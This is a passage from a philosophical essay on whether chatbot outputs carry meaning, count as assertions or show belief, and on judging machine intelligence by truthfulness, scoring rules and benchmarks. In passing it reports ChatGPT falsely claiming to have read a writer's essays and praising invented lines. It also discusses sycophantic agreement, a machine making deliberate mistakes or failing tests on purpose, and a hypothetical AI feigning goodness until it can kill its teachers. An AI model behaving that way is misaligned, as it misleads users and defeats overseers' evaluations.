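In one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they assume she is talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that what Sita said is false. If so, her intention fixed the meaning of "bat", even though her listeners had a more natural interpretation.

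They extend this from ambiguous words to all words. The same marks could belong to any number of possible languages, and conventions vary even within English. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain, so a speaker has to follow one set of conventions. This takes no conscious thought. It is enough for Sita's concept of the animal to lead her to say "bat".

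They argue that a language model has nothing like this. Software first splits a text into short strings of characters, called tokens, and gives each token a number. "Bat" gets the same number whether the text is about animals or sport. A model of the same design can also process protein sequences or brain scans, so they doubt that a language model can register that its numbers stand for words. Training teaches it to predict tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict the next one. It also picks tokens partly at random, and may give inconsistent answers to the same question.

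The point about "bat" is true only of the first step. Stone and Stojnić (2026) explain in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that a model then computes a new list of numbers for each occurrence of a word from the words around it. Training makes the numbers for "racket" differ depending on whether the nearby words are "tennis" and "serve" or "din" and "banging". They cite experiments that found that language models distinguish fine-grained word senses in this way.

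Stone and Stojnić also deny that meaning depends on intentions, even for human beings. Suppose a contestant in a quiz intends to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by mistake. The word keeps its ordinary meaning even though the contestant didn't intend to use it, so the sentence is false and the contestant loses the point. Or suppose a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to his child but sends it to a nurse by mistake. If the nurse tests a patient at four, she can fairly say that she followed his instructions.

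Stone and Stojnić hold that a sound or mark is a particular word because of the process that produced it. A speaker's brain selects an item from a store of words, and that item traces back through other speakers to the occasion when someone coined the word. The word's meaning comes from convention. A wave that happens to leave the shape of "Spain" in the sand has not produced a word, because it selected nothing. A language model does select among words, which it learned from texts that people wrote. They compare the model to a chess program, whose moves are real chess moves although the program doesn't intend to follow the rules.

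This account can also explain Sita's mistake without mentioning her intentions. She selected the word for the animal, so she said something false about an animal. The quiz example is harder for Hattiangadi and Schoubye to explain, because there the intention doesn't match the word, and the word determines what the sentence means.

It is less clear what determines whom a pronoun refers to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Either woman may be wearing the glasses, and either may own them. They argue that only the speaker's intention could settle this. Stone and Stojnić reply that rules of language fix what pronouns refer to, and offer "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People take "her" to mean Reagan and hear a mistake about his sex, although Thatcher would make more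 sense. A rule that matches the object of one clause with the object of the other seems to override the more sensible reading.

That example shows that a rule can override an intention, but not that rules settle every case. Stone and Stojnić accept that "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him" has two readings. Liz may be poking Phil because he tickled Stanley, or joining in against Stanley. Each reading settles who "him" is, but something else has to settle which reading a chatbot has produced. Perhaps in some cases nothing does, and a few of its sentences have no definite meaning, although "Madrid is the capital of Spain" does have one.

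### Borrowed meanings

A chatbot's words might instead get their meaning from the people who designed it. This explanation works well for older programs. A bank's form letter, a sign at a railway station or an automatic weather report means what it does because engineers decided which words should go with which data. Stone and Stojnić argue that nobody did this for chatbots. A chatbot usually has no set of data to put into words, and its behaviour comes from automatic adjustments to an enormous number of numerical settings.

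They illustrate this with a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg had with ChatGPT in 2025. She wanted help choosing essays to send to a literary agent, and ChatGPT offered to look at "those pieces". No designer had decided that the phrase should refer to Guinzburg's essays. The designers presumably intended the program's output to be English, and this may help to settle which language it is in, but such a general intention can't make "those pieces" refer to her essays.

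The meaning might instead come from the people who wrote the training text. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen defend a view like this. In an example Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt from them, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. Her claim is false, because Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano. Lucy can refer to him without any other information about him because she took the name from people who already used it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen see no reason why a language model couldn't do the same.

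Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that Lucy implicitly intends to use the name as the website did, whereas a model has no such intention. They also imagine a bank's chatbot that tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score. If most uses of "Muhammad" in its training text referred to a famous boxer, they argue, the chatbot's use of the name might also refer to the boxer. This objection again assumes that the model represents the name in the same way in every context.

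They argue more generally that what a model prints doesn't depend on what the words mean. They imagine a community whose language, English*, has the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings, and whose writings have the same statistical patterns. A model trained on those writings would have the same parameters and produce the same outputs as one trained on English.

Even if the conclusion is right, it doesn't follow that the outputs are meaningless. A photocopier responds only to patterns of light and dark, and would copy a book in English* exactly as it copies one in English. Yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are usually meaningful, because they preserve the meaning of the original. A chatbot, unlike a photocopier, makes new sentences. Whether this difference matters depends on whether familiar words in a familiar grammatical order are enough to give a new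 sentence its truth conditions. The rules for "Marie", "Jean" and "aime" in the previous section suggest that they are.

### What the dispute changes for a test

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can learn from chatbots. They compare a chatbot's output to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like an English sentence. A passer-by may read the trail by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call what the reader supplies "ersatz meaning", and say that it often leads to true beliefs and even knowledge.

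Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it prints that a bat is a mammal and can fly. On their view, nothing determines what "bat" means in this output. They advise readers to interpret the word in whichever way is likely to teach them the most, which here means taking it to refer to the animal.

This is good advice for learning but not for testing, because the observer has to settle the meanings before a test, as with "gorblax". If the questions are also unambiguous, Hattiangadi and Schoubye would agree with Stone and Stojnić about which sentences are correct, but would call the meanings ersatz.

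Even if Stone and Stojnić are right, it would not follow that any machine is intelligent. They imagine three programs that produce the same conversation. One secretly passes each message to a crowd of human workers. Another, which they stipulate has no mind, finds passages in a library and joins them by simple rules. The third is a present-day chatbot. On their view, the sentences mean the same thing in all three cases. They call meaning "a low bar", and a program's sentences can have meaning without the program being intelligent.

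They want it because nobody can call a meaningless sentence false. In Guinzburg's conversation, ChatGPT claimed to be reading her essays, "every word", though it had not retrieved them, and praised lines she had never written. To call these statements untrue, critics have to treat them as claims. Someone who accepts only ersatz meaning can still say that they were false as any English reader would understand them, which is a clumsier way to make the same complaint.

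### From meaning to asserting

Stone and Stojnić leave open whether ChatGPT itself asserted anything to Guinzburg. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) hold in *AI assertion* that a system can assert something only if its outputs have a descriptive function and the agents it deals with can sanction it. The second requirement comes from the idea that assertion is a social practice with norms.

A map has a descriptive function because it is meant to show how things are, and we can fault it for putting a river in the wrong place. Butlin and Viebahn hold that a language model lacks the descriptive function that assertion requires if it has only been pre-trained, that is, trained to continue text. This is plausible, since the most likely continuation of a conspiracy theorist's blog is more of the conspiracy theory, and a model that produces it has made no error in its task.

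Developers usually train a model further before releasing it. Butlin and Viebahn allow that a model's outputs may acquire a descriptive function if this training is for correctness or "groundedness". But they hold that such a model still can't assert anything, because the people who talk to it can't impose sanctions on it.

It may be possible to sanction a chatbot for misleading people. Users stop believing a chatbot that has misled them, just as they stop believing an unreliable colleague. But the colleague can notice the loss of trust, mind it and take more care. Developers can retrain a chatbot to make fewer errors, but the user it misled cannot. Whether chatbots can be sanctioned therefore depends on whether a sanction has to matter to whoever receives it, and someone who thinks chatbots make assertions could reasonably ask why it has to.

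People may also assert things through a chatbot. A bank that sends form letters asserts what is in them, even though no employee has read each one. Butlin and Viebahn discuss AI systems that generate such "proxy assertions" for people. In these cases someone is answerable if the statement is false. It is harder to say who asserts something when a chatbot gives a stranger an answer that nobody at the company foresaw or would endorse.

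In *Chatting with Bots* (2024), Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne think the arguments for and against saying that chatbots assert things are both too strong to dismiss. They reject the idea that chatbots are only proxies for people and the idea that users merely pretend chatbots assert things. Their middle position draws on how children learn to assert. A small child's early statements are something like assertions, before the child has mastered everything adults do in asserting. Williams and Bayne call this "proto-assertion" and think chatbots are capable of it.

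### Does a speaker have to care?

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, denies that chatbots assert anything. The argument many people think of first is that assertion requires belief and intention, which chatbots lack, but Almotahari thinks this establishes too little. A defender of chatbots can give up the word "assertion", call what chatbots do "quasi-assertion", and insist that it passes on knowledge in the same way. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller, for example, compare an airport announcement by a human employee with the same announcement by a computer. The message has the same function, and passengers learn the same thing from it.

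Almotahari looks for a deeper difference in cooperation, drawing on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. His argument, slightly condensed, is:

1. A cooperative speaker must have what he calls discursive respect. This is a disposition to give proper weight to the other person's goal in the conversation, and to act accordingly.
2. Present-day language models cannot have discursive respect.
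3. So they cannot be cooperative speakers.
4. Making an assertion requires the ability to pass on knowledge as people do in the best cases, which requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker.
5. So present-day language models cannot make assertions.

The reason for step 2 is moral. In an activity that depends on cooperation, someone who receives respect but doesn't return it is "mooching". So if a chatbot had discursive respect for its users, they would owe it respect in return. Almotahari holds that we owe language models no such respect, and concludes that they have none for us.

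One difficulty is that the definition of discursive respect mentions only a disposition, and a well-trained chatbot does seem disposed to find out what a user wants to know and to answer accordingly. Almotahari could say that the chatbot doesn't really deliberate, but then the conclusion would rest on a claim about its psychology, and the moral argument would add little. Someone could also accept that a chatbot has the disposition but deny that users owe it anything, because mooching is unfair to a person who has interests of their own, and a chatbot may have none.

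Even if the argument succeeds, little follows from it about intelligence. A highly intelligent machine that was wholly indifferent to its listeners, and could not be otherwise, would be unable to assert anything in Almotahari's sense. According to Butlin and Viebahn, the same is true of an equally intelligent machine that nobody could sanction. Both accounts make assertion depend on the speaker's relations with other people, and a system may lack these however well it reasons.

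### The case for full speakers

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go to the opposite extreme in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). Stone and Stojnić quote their thesis that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", on a par with human beings. Cappelen and Dever hold that it asserts, asks, suggests and commands because it knows, believes and wants things.

Cappelen and Dever start from the observation that users make sense of what a chatbot does by attributing a whole set of beliefs, desires and abilities to it together. They argue that these attributions are so reliable that philosophers should be very cautious about mistrusting them. If a theory of assertion or intention excludes chatbots, the fault may be in the theory, because philosophers built it with only human beings in mind.

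Guinzburg's conversation is an awkward case for this argument. She assumed, as most users would have, that ChatGPT could read her essays and had an opinion about them, and she was wrong. Her mistake shows that a natural and convenient attribution can be badly wrong, so such attributions need checking. It doesn't prove that ChatGPT asserted nothing, since false assertions are still assertions.

Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever don't explain what a chatbot's intentions could consist in. Developers train a chatbot with a program that scores possible replies by how much human raters would like them. The program scores the text, not the propositions it expresses. Stone and Stojnić imagine a user who asks whether P or Q is right and adds "I think it's P." If Q is right, a flattering chatbot might reply "Yes, it's Q", favouring the word "yes" regardless of what it would mean there.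 They also point out that someone who forms an intention becomes committed to it and stops considering some alternatives, and they see no clear sign of this in how chatbots choose their words.

This shows that a chatbot may produce its sentences very differently from a person. Cappelen and Dever can reply that the difference doesn't matter as long as the attributions work. To assess that reply, we need to know how well the attributions work.

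### Belief as a successful prediction

The reply rests on interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour well enough. Its best-known defender, the philosopher Daniel Dennett, pointed out that the practical way to predict a chess computer's next move is to ask what a rational player who knew the position and wanted to win would do. More recently, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have applied the view to ChatGPT. They require the predictions to follow from assuming that the system is rational and has those particular beliefs and desires.

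Goldstein and Lederman ask only about the predictions, whereas Davidson also required a history of contact with the world. Their approach lets researchers test a chatbot for beliefs without first settling where its words got their meaning.

An economist and a computer scientist have tried to do so. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether a single number, which they interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict a model's answers to many different questions about the same case. They tested nine models, ranging from Gemma 3 4B, which is small, to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases from each of three domains:

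- In the medical domain, the model read a short profile of a patient, and the unknown fact was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease.
- In the social domain, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The unknown fact was whether a certain player was one.
- In the scientific domain, it read a description of a survey experiment with two conditions, and the unknown fact was which of them had produced the higher average result.

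For every case they collected 16 outputs. Three reported how likely the unknown fact was: a probability, a choice from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among five probability ranges. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient, and the remaining 12 came from four decisions, each worded in three ways.

For example, under one prompt, the model had to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. Under another, it could take a bet that would win four points if the patient had the disease and lose one point otherwise. Under the last, missing a sick patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one. These are the same decision for anyone who wants the best average result. If the probability of disease is 30%, the bet gains 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 points on average, so it is worth accepting. At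 10% it loses half a point on average, and at 20% it breaks even.

Smolin and Wilder then supposed that, for each case, the model has some degree of belief *z* between 0 and 1, and that the chance of a "yes" to a given question rises with *z* according to

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of *z*

where the log-odds of a probability *p* are the logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). The numbers α and β belong to the question and stay the same from case to case, and β has to be positive. If α is 2.2 and β is 2, for instance, the model says "yes" about 10% of the time when *z* is 0.1, half the time when *z* is 0.25, and 90% of the time when *z* is 0.5. A larger β would make the change from "no" to "yes" more abrupt.

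These restrictions make the experiment informative. Without them, a complicated enough formula could encode any pattern of answers in one number. They require that a higher degree of belief always make "yes" more likely, as it should if *z* is anything like a belief.

Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β from some of the cases. For each case they had held back, they worked out *z* from the three reports alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, predicting the reports from the decisions. They scored the predictions by concordance. Suppose the model decided to screen one patient but not another. The prediction ranks this pair correctly if it gave the first patient the higher chance of screening. Concordance is the share of such pairs ranked correctly, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

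For the most capable models, concordance was between about 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the outputs. Weaker models scored much lower. A version with two hidden numbers instead of one did no better, nor did one with more flexible curves.

When Smolin and Wilder fitted their formula to two of the domains, or to two of the three wordings, it still predicted the most capable models' decisions in the remaining one very accurately. Its predictions for weaker models lost much more accuracy. Weaker models also tended to accept a bet only at a higher probability than the one at which they made the same decision worded differently. The strongest models showed little of this difference.

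For the best models, the probability that a model stated had over 90% of the above-chance power to predict its decisions that all its other answers had together. So when a capable model said that something was 30% likely, it mostly decided as if it were. We expect this, among other things, of a person who sincerely asserts something.

It also weakens Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument from randomness. Smolin and Wilder kept random token sampling on throughout, at a fairly high setting, and the capable models' decisions were still coherent. But the randomness did have an effect. In another experiment, they had two mid-range models write five separate passages of reasoning about each case, then asked for a probability five times after each passage. Differences between the passages accounted for about half the variation in the answers for a case. So a degree of belief may belong partly to the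 model and partly to a particular conversation, and two users of the same chatbot may be dealing with different beliefs.

### What coherent answers leave open

The concordance scores compare a model's answers with each other, not with the facts. A model that consistently rated the healthiest patients as most at risk of kidney disease and refused to screen the others could have a concordance of 0.95 and still be wrong nearly every time.

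A simple program could also do well. A few lines of code could compute a risk of kidney disease from age and blood pressure, print it when asked, and compare it with whatever threshold the question implies. The program's answers would be perfectly coherent, and an interpretationist could accept that it has a belief of a very thin kind. Someone who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt interpretationism, or at least to demand predictions over a wider range of behaviour. The language models did show more range than the program would, since each handled patients, games and experiments. But each task was still a single decision about one yes-or-no fact, with the relevant information in the prompt, and Smolin and Wilder leave longer tasks to future work.

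The experiment also provides much more evidence about belief than about desire. Most of the prompts gave the model a target, such as a number of points or a ratio of costs. A model that follows these instructions may have no other aims.

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that language models believe anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would probably take that position, because they require a belief to involve an internal state that stands for something in the world, and the experiment measured only outputs. The results do count against the narrower objection that chatbots lack beliefs because their answers are incoherent, since the most capable models' answers were mostly coherent.

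### Checking sentences that nobody asserts

A thermometer's readings can match those of a better instrument 99 times out of 100, but nobody thinks that the thermometer asserts anything. Almotahari suggests that language models might be like reliable clocks. People can learn the time from a person or from a clock, but he cites the philosopher Edward Craig's distinction between an informant, who tells us something, and an indicator, from which we can tell something.

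A test of accuracy therefore doesn't need assertion, and an observer can run one before philosophers agree about sanctions or respect. But the observer still needs a way to decide which sentences count. A thermometer shows only the temperature, while a chatbot also writes stories, drafts advertisements and plays characters, and a false sentence in a detective story shouldn't count as an error. With a person, we would count only what they assert. For a chatbot, the observer can ask direct questions of fact, say that the answers should be true, and decide in advance to count only those answers.

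An observer who treats a chatbot as an indicator loses one reason to trust it. People can be held responsible for asserting falsehoods, which gives listeners a reason to trust them even on matters the listeners can't check. An indicator can't be held responsible, so an observer can rely on it only as far as is justified by its past record and the similarity between old questions and new ones. That is usually enough for a thermometer, because it is used to answer the same question every day.

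## Can a system say true things without intelligence, or be intelligent and say false ones?

An accurate thermometer is no more intelligent than a broken one. A good encyclopaedia contains a vast number of true sentences, and a pocket calculator correctly multiplies almost any two numbers that fit on its screen, but neither is intelligent.

The intelligence behind these things belongs to their editors and engineers, but an observer can't tell that by checking only whether the output is true.

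A short program can do even better with little help from its makers. It prints "Either it is raining in Lima or it is not raining in Lima", then the same sentence about Oslo and every other city in an atlas. Logicians call such sentences tautologies, because they are true whatever the world is like. The program is never wrong, so a larger share of its statements are true than those of any weather forecaster. Judging machines only by that share therefore favours those that convey as little information as possible.

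### How much a claim says

*An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (Carnap and Bar-Hillel, 1952) measures the information in a sentence by how many possibilities the sentence excludes. Its example is a census of a village with three inhabitants, which records only whether each is male or female and young or old. Each inhabitant fits one of four descriptions, so the census has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible results. "The first inhabitant is female" leaves 32 of them. "The first is a young man and the second a young woman" leaves only four, so it contains more information.

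If all 64 results are equally probable, the first sentence has a prior probability (its probability before anyone checks) of 1/2, and the second of 1/16. The information content of a claim with prior probability *p* is

information content = −log₂ *p*

measured in bits. The first sentence carries 1 bit and the second carries 4. Each extra bit halves the possibilities that remain. A tautology excludes nothing, so its probability is 1 and it carries 0 bits.

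Suppose an observer hides a coin in one of eight boxes 100 times, and each time asks two machines where it is. The first machine always answers that the coin is in one of the boxes. All 100 of its claims are true, but they carry no information because they were certain to be true. The second machine names a specific box each time and is right 60 times. Each of its claims has a prior probability of one in eight, so it carries 3 bits of information.

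Everything the first machine says is true, compared with 60% of what the second says. But anything could do what the first machine does. Guessing a box each time would give only about 12 correct answers, and the chance of getting 60 or more that way is less than one in a billion billion billion, so the second machine's answers must depend somehow on where the coin is.

Information content can't replace truth as the score, because false claims have it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) describes a caterer for an event that exactly 200 people will attend. "There will be 201 people" is false but more informative than "There will be between 100 and 200 people", which is true. A contradiction has a probability of zero, so its information content is infinite. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this result, calling a contradiction "too informative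 to be true". The philosopher Luciano Floridi avoids it by counting only true content as information, but this excludes the claim of 201 people, which the caterer would do better to believe.

Mathematics causes a different problem, because Carnap and Bar-Hillel assigned zero information to any sentence that is true in every possible situation, such as "17 × 19 = 323". They had in mind an ideal listener who already knows all of logic and mathematics. By that standard, a great mathematician's life's work carries no information, so the measure is useless for judging mathematicians. Carnap and Bar-Hillel allowed that such sentences can inform real people, and an observer can measure information against a real person's uncertainty instead. For someone who knows only that 17 × 19 is a three-digit number, and considers all 900 equally likely, the answer carries about 9.8 bits.

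Measuring information excludes the program that prints tautologies, but the calculator still scores very highly, and so does the encyclopaedia when it tells readers things they didn't know.

### Rewarding honest confidence

If a machine only names a box, the observer can't tell whether it is nearly certain or barely better than guessing. The observer can instead ask it for the probability of each box and, once the coin turns up, score those probabilities with a formula called a scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by stating what they really believe.

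One such rule takes the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the right answer. Comparing this with the score of someone who gives every box one chance in eight yields a gain in bits:

gain = log₂ (probability given to the right box ÷ 1/8)

Suppose the second machine picks one box as the most likely in each round and is right 60% of the time. It has no evidence favouring any of the other seven, so it divides the remaining probability equally among them. The table shows its gain for different levels of stated confidence in its pick.

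| Probability stated for the favourite | Gain when right | Gain when wrong | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 1.26 | −0.32 | 0.63 |
| 60% | 2.26 | −1.13 | 0.91 |
| 90% | 2.85 | −3.13 | 0.46 |
| 100% | 3 | unlimited loss | unlimited loss |

At 60%, for example, the average is 0.6 × 2.26 − 0.4 × 1.13 = 0.91 bits. Claiming 90% would halve that average. The first machine, which favours no box, gains nothing however long the game lasts.

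Counting true answers would miss differences in stated confidence, because a machine that states 30%, 60% or 90% names the same box each time and is right equally often. Gneiting and Raftery therefore classify the success rate as proper but not strictly proper, because honesty gets the best average score but so do some dishonest statements. Some plausible rules are worse because they reward exaggeration. If the observer scored the machine by the probability it had given to the right box, honestly stating 60% would score about 0.38 on average, while claiming certainty would score 0.6.

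Under the logarithmic rule, one false claim made with complete certainty outweighs any number of successes. The Brier score, proposed in 1950, is also strictly proper, but it uses squared errors and its penalties are limited. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), in the 1970s such rules became a principled way to assess forecasts, with uses in meteorology, economics and psychology.

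Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 60% likely happen about 60% of the time. They can easily achieve this by saying little. As Gneiting and Raftery explain, a forecast of the temperature in Seattle on 4 July that repeats the historical record is calibrated by construction, but it usually spreads its probabilities over a wide range of temperatures. Giving every box one chance in eight is calibrated too. Gneiting and Raftery hold that a good forecaster should be as definite as possible while remaining calibrated.

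They also warn that scores are directly comparable only when the forecasters answered the same questions, because some things are easier to predict than others. A machine that forecasts rain in the Sahara will score much better than one that forecasts rain in Scotland, even if the Sahara machine is cruder. The same caution applies to AI benchmark scores.

Even a fair comparison wouldn't show that the winner was intelligent. A computer model of the atmosphere can forecast tomorrow's weather better than most people, but it can't do anything else.

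### True by luck

Philosophers have long held that a belief can be true without being knowledge. In Bertrand Russell's example, a man looks at a stopped clock just when it happens to show the right time. His belief is true, and he has no reason to distrust the clock, but he doesn't know what time it is.

Edmund Gettier described a more elaborate case in 1963. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job, and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job, and he also has ten coins in his own pocket without knowing it. His conclusion is well justified, but it is true only by luck.

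An observer can expose much of this luck by asking more questions. The man with the stopped clock will be wrong if asked again an hour later. But a wrong answer doesn't always reflect badly on the person who gives it. In Alvin Goldman's well-known case, a driver passes through a district full of fake barns, which are only painted fronts, and happens to look at the one real barn. Many philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn, because any of the others would have fooled him. Yet he is just as intelligent as he would be in a district full of real barns, so knowledge can depend on a person's surroundings in a way that intelligence does not.

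Understanding is closer to what an observer wants to find. Duncan Pritchard gives the example of a child who learns from a parent that faulty wiring caused the fire that destroyed their house. The child knows why the house burned down, but has no idea how wiring can start a fire. An observer could soon discover this by asking the child whether the fire would have happened with the electricity switched off.

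People can also show understanding by saying something false. Carnap and Bar-Hillel mention that the theory of ideal gases is very important in physics, although no real gas is ideal. A physicist who explains the pressure in a tyre by treating the air as an ideal gas describes something that doesn't exist. Someone who has memorised the tyre's exact pressure says something true but may not understand it.

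In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) showed how questioning can reveal understanding. He imagined an oral examination of a machine that has written a sonnet beginning "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas.

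The examiner still judges whether the machine's answers are right, but each question depends on the previous answer, so a machine that has only learnt the poem soon runs out of things to say. Floridi has a similar idea about knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that a piece of true information counts as knowledge if and only if it belongs to a network of questions and answers that correctly accounts for it.

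### Intelligent and wrong

In a 1947 lecture, Turing said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (cited in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*). His 1950 paper describes a mathematical result that rules out infallibility for any machine that has to answer every question. Suppose an engineer asks a machine that answers yes-or-no questions whether a second machine will ever say "yes". The engineer has built the second machine to work out how the first will answer this question and then do the opposite. If the first answers "yes", the second never says "yes", and if the first answers "no", the second says "yes", so either answer is false. The first machine can avoid a false answer only by giving none. Turing added that nobody had proved that humans are free of such limits.

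Most mistakes have more ordinary causes. Turing distinguished errors of functioning, which result from a mechanical or electrical fault, from errors of conclusion, in which a machine prints something false. A machine in perfect working order might type "0 = 1" repeatedly. It might also generalise from examples, as scientists do, and any method of doing so will sometimes lead to false conclusions. Turing remarked that most English children conclude that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

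Good scientists also reach false conclusions when their theories are wrong. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's theory of gravity to explain why Uranus was straying from its expected path. He calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that place. Mercury was straying too, and in 1859 he attributed this to unseen matter close to the Sun. Astronomers searched for decades for a planet there, which they called Vulcan, but it does not exist. Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 with a new theory of gravity. An examiner who counted only true conclusions would have passed Le Verrier in 1846 and failed him in 1859, although his reasoning was much the same.

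False evidence can make a good reasoner do worse than a bad one. If a laboratory mixes up two patients' blood samples, a competent doctor will read both results correctly and give each patient the other's diagnosis. A doctor who ignored the results and guessed might diagnose one patient correctly.

Unlike the speakers in these cases, a liar isn't trying to say something true, and lying well takes intelligence. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about 30 seconds, gets the answer 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he later explains that a machine playing the imitation game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would give it away. To do this well, it would have to know which mistakes people make.

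Suppose someone knows which of eight boxes holds a coin but, when asked 100 times, always names one of the other seven. Someone who was guessing would have only about a 1 in 630,000 chance of getting every answer wrong, so an observer can tell that the liar knows something. A more careful liar would name boxes at random and seem ignorant.

A liar may also tell the truth while it is useful. A commenter on *A Simple Solution to the FAI Problem* imagined people trying to raise an AI to be good when all it wanted was to make paperclips. It would politely follow its lessons until it no longer needed to, then kill its teachers for the iron in their bodies. Until then, its answers might be as accurate as an honest machine's.

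Some intelligent agents may say nothing at all, like a prisoner who refuses to speak. The proportion of their claims that are true is then undefined rather than low, because they have made none.

### A stricter test of assertions

These counterexamples suggest a better test, in which the machine must make informative, well-calibrated claims about unfamiliar subjects and give reasons that hold up under questioning.

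The program that prints tautologies fails because its claims carry no information. So does a forecaster that always repeats the historical average. Lucky guesses stop helping once there are enough questions. The encyclopaedia has no entry on anything that happened after it went to press, and it can't answer an objection.

The calculator is harder to exclude. It can solve a sum nobody has written down, so in one sense it can answer new questions. It can't explain its answer, but a slightly longer program could print every step of the working and justify each one by a rule of arithmetic. The examiner therefore has to ask new kinds of question, as well as new questions of the same kind. This excludes both the calculator and the model of the atmosphere, and brings the test closer to one of general intelligence.

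Le Verrier could pass, since his reasons were good and he had already found Neptune by the same method. But the examiners would have to judge his reasons by the evidence available in 1859. The doctor could pass too if the examiners supplied the blood results themselves and asked what followed from them. In both cases the examiners would be marking the reasoning, and the truth of the conclusion would matter only as evidence of the reasoning's quality.

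Some systems would still pass when they should not. Stone and Stojnić's program with a hidden crowd of human workers could pass, but only because the workers are intelligent. Another machine might pass by looking up its replies in an enormous stored table. A fluent machine might invent a convincing reason for an answer it reached in some other way, as people do. Further questions may expose the invention, unless the machine can defend invented reasons as well as real ones.

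An agent that lies or stays silent can still choose to fail a test. A strictly proper scoring rule gives a forecaster a reason to be honest only if it wants a high score. A forecaster that wants to appear unintelligent can use the same rule to work out which answers will score badly.

How much this matters depends on how many intelligent systems have a reason to hide. Suppose again that 100 out of 1,000 systems are intelligent, and that 90% of the intelligent systems and 3% of the others pass. Of the 883 that fail, 10 are intelligent, or about 1.1%. If half of the intelligent systems deliberately failed or refused to answer, there would be 928 failures, of which 55, or about 5.9%, would be intelligent systems. An observer who thinks a machine may gain by failing should therefore be slower to conclude from a failure that it isn't intelligent.

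## What do measured rates of true answers show about AI systems?

Researchers usually test language models' assertions with a benchmark, which is a set of questions with an answer key. The result is a percentage, and how informative it is depends on how they chose the questions and which responses they give credit for.

### Short questions of fact

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a collection of short questions that each have one indisputable answer. According to *HalluLens* (2025), it has 4,326 questions on subjects such as science, history and entertainment. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of 2024, each got fewer than 40% of them right.

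SimpleQA is useful for comparing models, but a score of 40% is not an estimate of how often a model's answers are true in ordinary use. Wei and colleagues looked for questions that GPT-4, an earlier model, answered incorrectly. A teacher who sets only the questions that last year's class got wrong will see low marks this year too, even from pupils who know a great deal.

Markers grade each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, because Wei and colleagues also wanted to find out whether models "know what they know". An ideal model would answer as many questions as it could and decline those it wasn't confident about.

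Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found wrong answers in SimpleQA's key, as well as redundant questions and a skewed choice of topics. They produced a cleaner set of 1,000 questions and reported scores as F1, which combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share of its attempts that are right:

F1 = 2 × correct answers ÷ (all questions + questions attempted)

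Suppose one model attempts all 1,000 questions and gets 550 right, while a second attempts only 600 and gets 450 right. The second model gives 100 fewer correct answers, but it makes 150 false claims, compared with the first model's 450. Its F1 is 900 ÷ 1,600, or about 56%, slightly higher than the first model's 55%.

In September 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F1 score, 55.6%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Haas and colleagues work at Google, so an independent ranking would be more convincing. Developers have since released much stronger models.

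Even a perfect score on SimpleQA Verified would be weak evidence of general intelligence, because the test measures how well a model recalls facts from its training without looking them up. An encyclopaedia contains more of these facts without being intelligent, and a brilliant person who grew up on a remote island might know none of them.

### Questions for experts

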